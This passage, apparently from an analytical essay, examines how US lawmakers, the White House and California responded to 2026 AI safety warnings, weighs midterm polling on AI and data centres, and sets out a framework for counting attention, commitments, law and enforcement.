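Employees of both companies had issued warnings before. The response this time was broader and included lawmakers who rarely join debates about AI, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up". Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, said that Congress could not ignore "the realities of AI". "This is scary stuff," said Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee.

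None of these lawmakers explained what they had believed before or exactly what changed their minds. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, said that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thinks the breach and the resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. Both men know the subject well, but neither was reporting a survey of members.

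Some Republicans, including Cruz and Sacks, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes, even though Cruz also called the subject scary. Coxon said the decision was his own. Lawmakers reacted whether or not he had planned it with others, but a party that suspects a campaign will probably pay less attention to the next person who resigns.

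Three days after the flurry of activity in Congress, Amodei published his call for a slower pace. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that nobody should rush AI legislation, and WLRN pointed out that the House had one week left before it adjourned for the election. Trump dismissed Amodei's call, but on 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, under which internal and external auditors would assess the companies' safety. The accord leaves the companies to police themselves and has no penalties, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

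California was already further along. On 9 September Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The legislature had to pass the bill before he could sign it, so Coxon's warning that week can't have prompted it.

### What voters had in mind

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters seemed to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI. In one exit poll, cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

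That figure is easy to misread, because a voter can call any number of things a major factor. In the exit poll by CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. Asked to pick a single issue, voters most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy. In a second analysis, CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum" on Trump, whose approval was 38 per cent in the early results.

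The 56 per cent figure also combines AI with data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, of whom 65 per cent opposed having a data centre in their community. When the researchers asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to restrict data centres, but people can oppose a building because it is noisy and uses a lot of water without supporting tests of AI models.

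When pollsters ask about AI directly, people favour caution. In September, 64 per cent of Americans said in an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast, and Wiblin cites four in five who want safety rules even if they slow development. This is good evidence of what people would accept, but weaker evidence that they will punish a legislator who does nothing. The Senate's first move after the election fits the local complaints better. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of powering data centres.

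### What had become law by December

In early December 2026, no federal statute required developers of frontier models to test them for dangerous abilities, report incidents or hold back a release. The June executive order and the September accord were voluntary. The export order had been binding, but it applied only to Anthropic and lasted less than three weeks. The general safety duties in the United States came from the states, mainly California.

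On 10 September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Nearly three months later, with the new Congress due to meet in January, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

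Lawmakers also disputed who would write the legislation. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take over some of their work. But more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI safety caucus, which intends to help Congress respond when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised.

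Trump still opposed anything he thought would hinder the industry, so he might veto a bill that Congress passed. If every Democrat supports a bill, it needs four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks overcoming a filibuster is within reach but overriding a veto would be very hard. He suggests attaching AI measures to bills that a president can't easily veto, such as the defence budget, and starting with measures that both parties may like, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

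The executive branch can move faster when it already has the power to act. On 7 November The New York Times published an investigation into approvals for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's chips. Nine days later Commerce issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Officials may well have been working on the rule already. But like the June suspension, it was binding, relied on Commerce's export-control powers and arose partly from concern about China. How quickly a government acts may depend as much on the powers it already has as on how alarming the signal is.

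### Events too close together

The breach, the designation, the resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace all happened within 60 days, and an election followed less than eight weeks later. A senator who spoke out in mid-September could have been reacting to any or all of them.

The events also strengthened one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the breach alone would have led ten lawmakers to call for new rules, the resignation alone would have led another ten, and the two together led 60. With only one of the events, 50 fewer lawmakers would have called for new rules. Each event therefore seems to deserve credit for 50 of the 60, which adds up to 100, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

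The weak reaction to earlier staff warnings suggests that something like this happened. Coxon's claim that companies can't control their systems was easier to believe two months after the breach. Similarly, Mythos may have made officials more willing to act on Jassy's warning in June. A threshold announcement that leads to no action in its first month can still affect how people respond to the next event, and the table above doesn't count this effect.

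With those cautions, the record mostly supports Anthropic's remark. The two formal announcements in the table, in May 2025 and September 2026, drew no clear response. Mythos is a partial exception, but in that case Anthropic withheld a product and bankers could say what they stood to lose. The table includes only well-known cases, and counting every designation, including OpenAI's first "High" rating in cybersecurity in February 2026, would probably make threshold announcements look even less effective.

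Better evidence would have to come from views recorded at the time. A researcher could ask the same congressional offices the same five questions every three months, or collect dated drafts of bills to see which predated an incident. Comparing countries would also help, because British and European legislators read about the same breach and resignation but were not facing an American election.

### Attention, commitments, law and enforcement

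Campaigners, companies and officials can all find something in 2026 to call a success. They are often counting different things.

| Result | What to count | Example from 2026 | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Lawmakers who speak or ask questions for the first time | The reaction to Coxon | Counting the same few enthusiasts again |
| Commitment | Promises with a name, a date and a way to check them | The White House accord | Treating a president's signature as a legal duty |
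| Law | Duties in force, with a penalty | California's auditor law, but no federal equivalent | Counting bills that someone has introduced |
| Enforcement | Orders, inspections and fines | The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Assuming that a forceful act has a sound legal basis |

Governments don't always go through these steps in order. In June Washington went straight to enforcement without a law written for the purpose, and in September a lot of attention produced only a voluntary accord. A legislature can also pass a law that nobody enforces, so the last row needs checking even after a bill passes.

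AISI's result of 1 December on its hardest test network can also be used to test Anthropic's remark, this time with a finding from a government body. Anyone who wants to learn from it should write down now what would count as a response in each row, and by what date. These might be a parliamentary or congressional hearing on the result by March 2027, a developer's agreement by June to a test against a live security team, and a legal duty, in place by the end of the year, to run such tests. They should also note which lawmakers cite the result when explaining their votes, because the new Congress that arrives in January would have taken up AI anyway.
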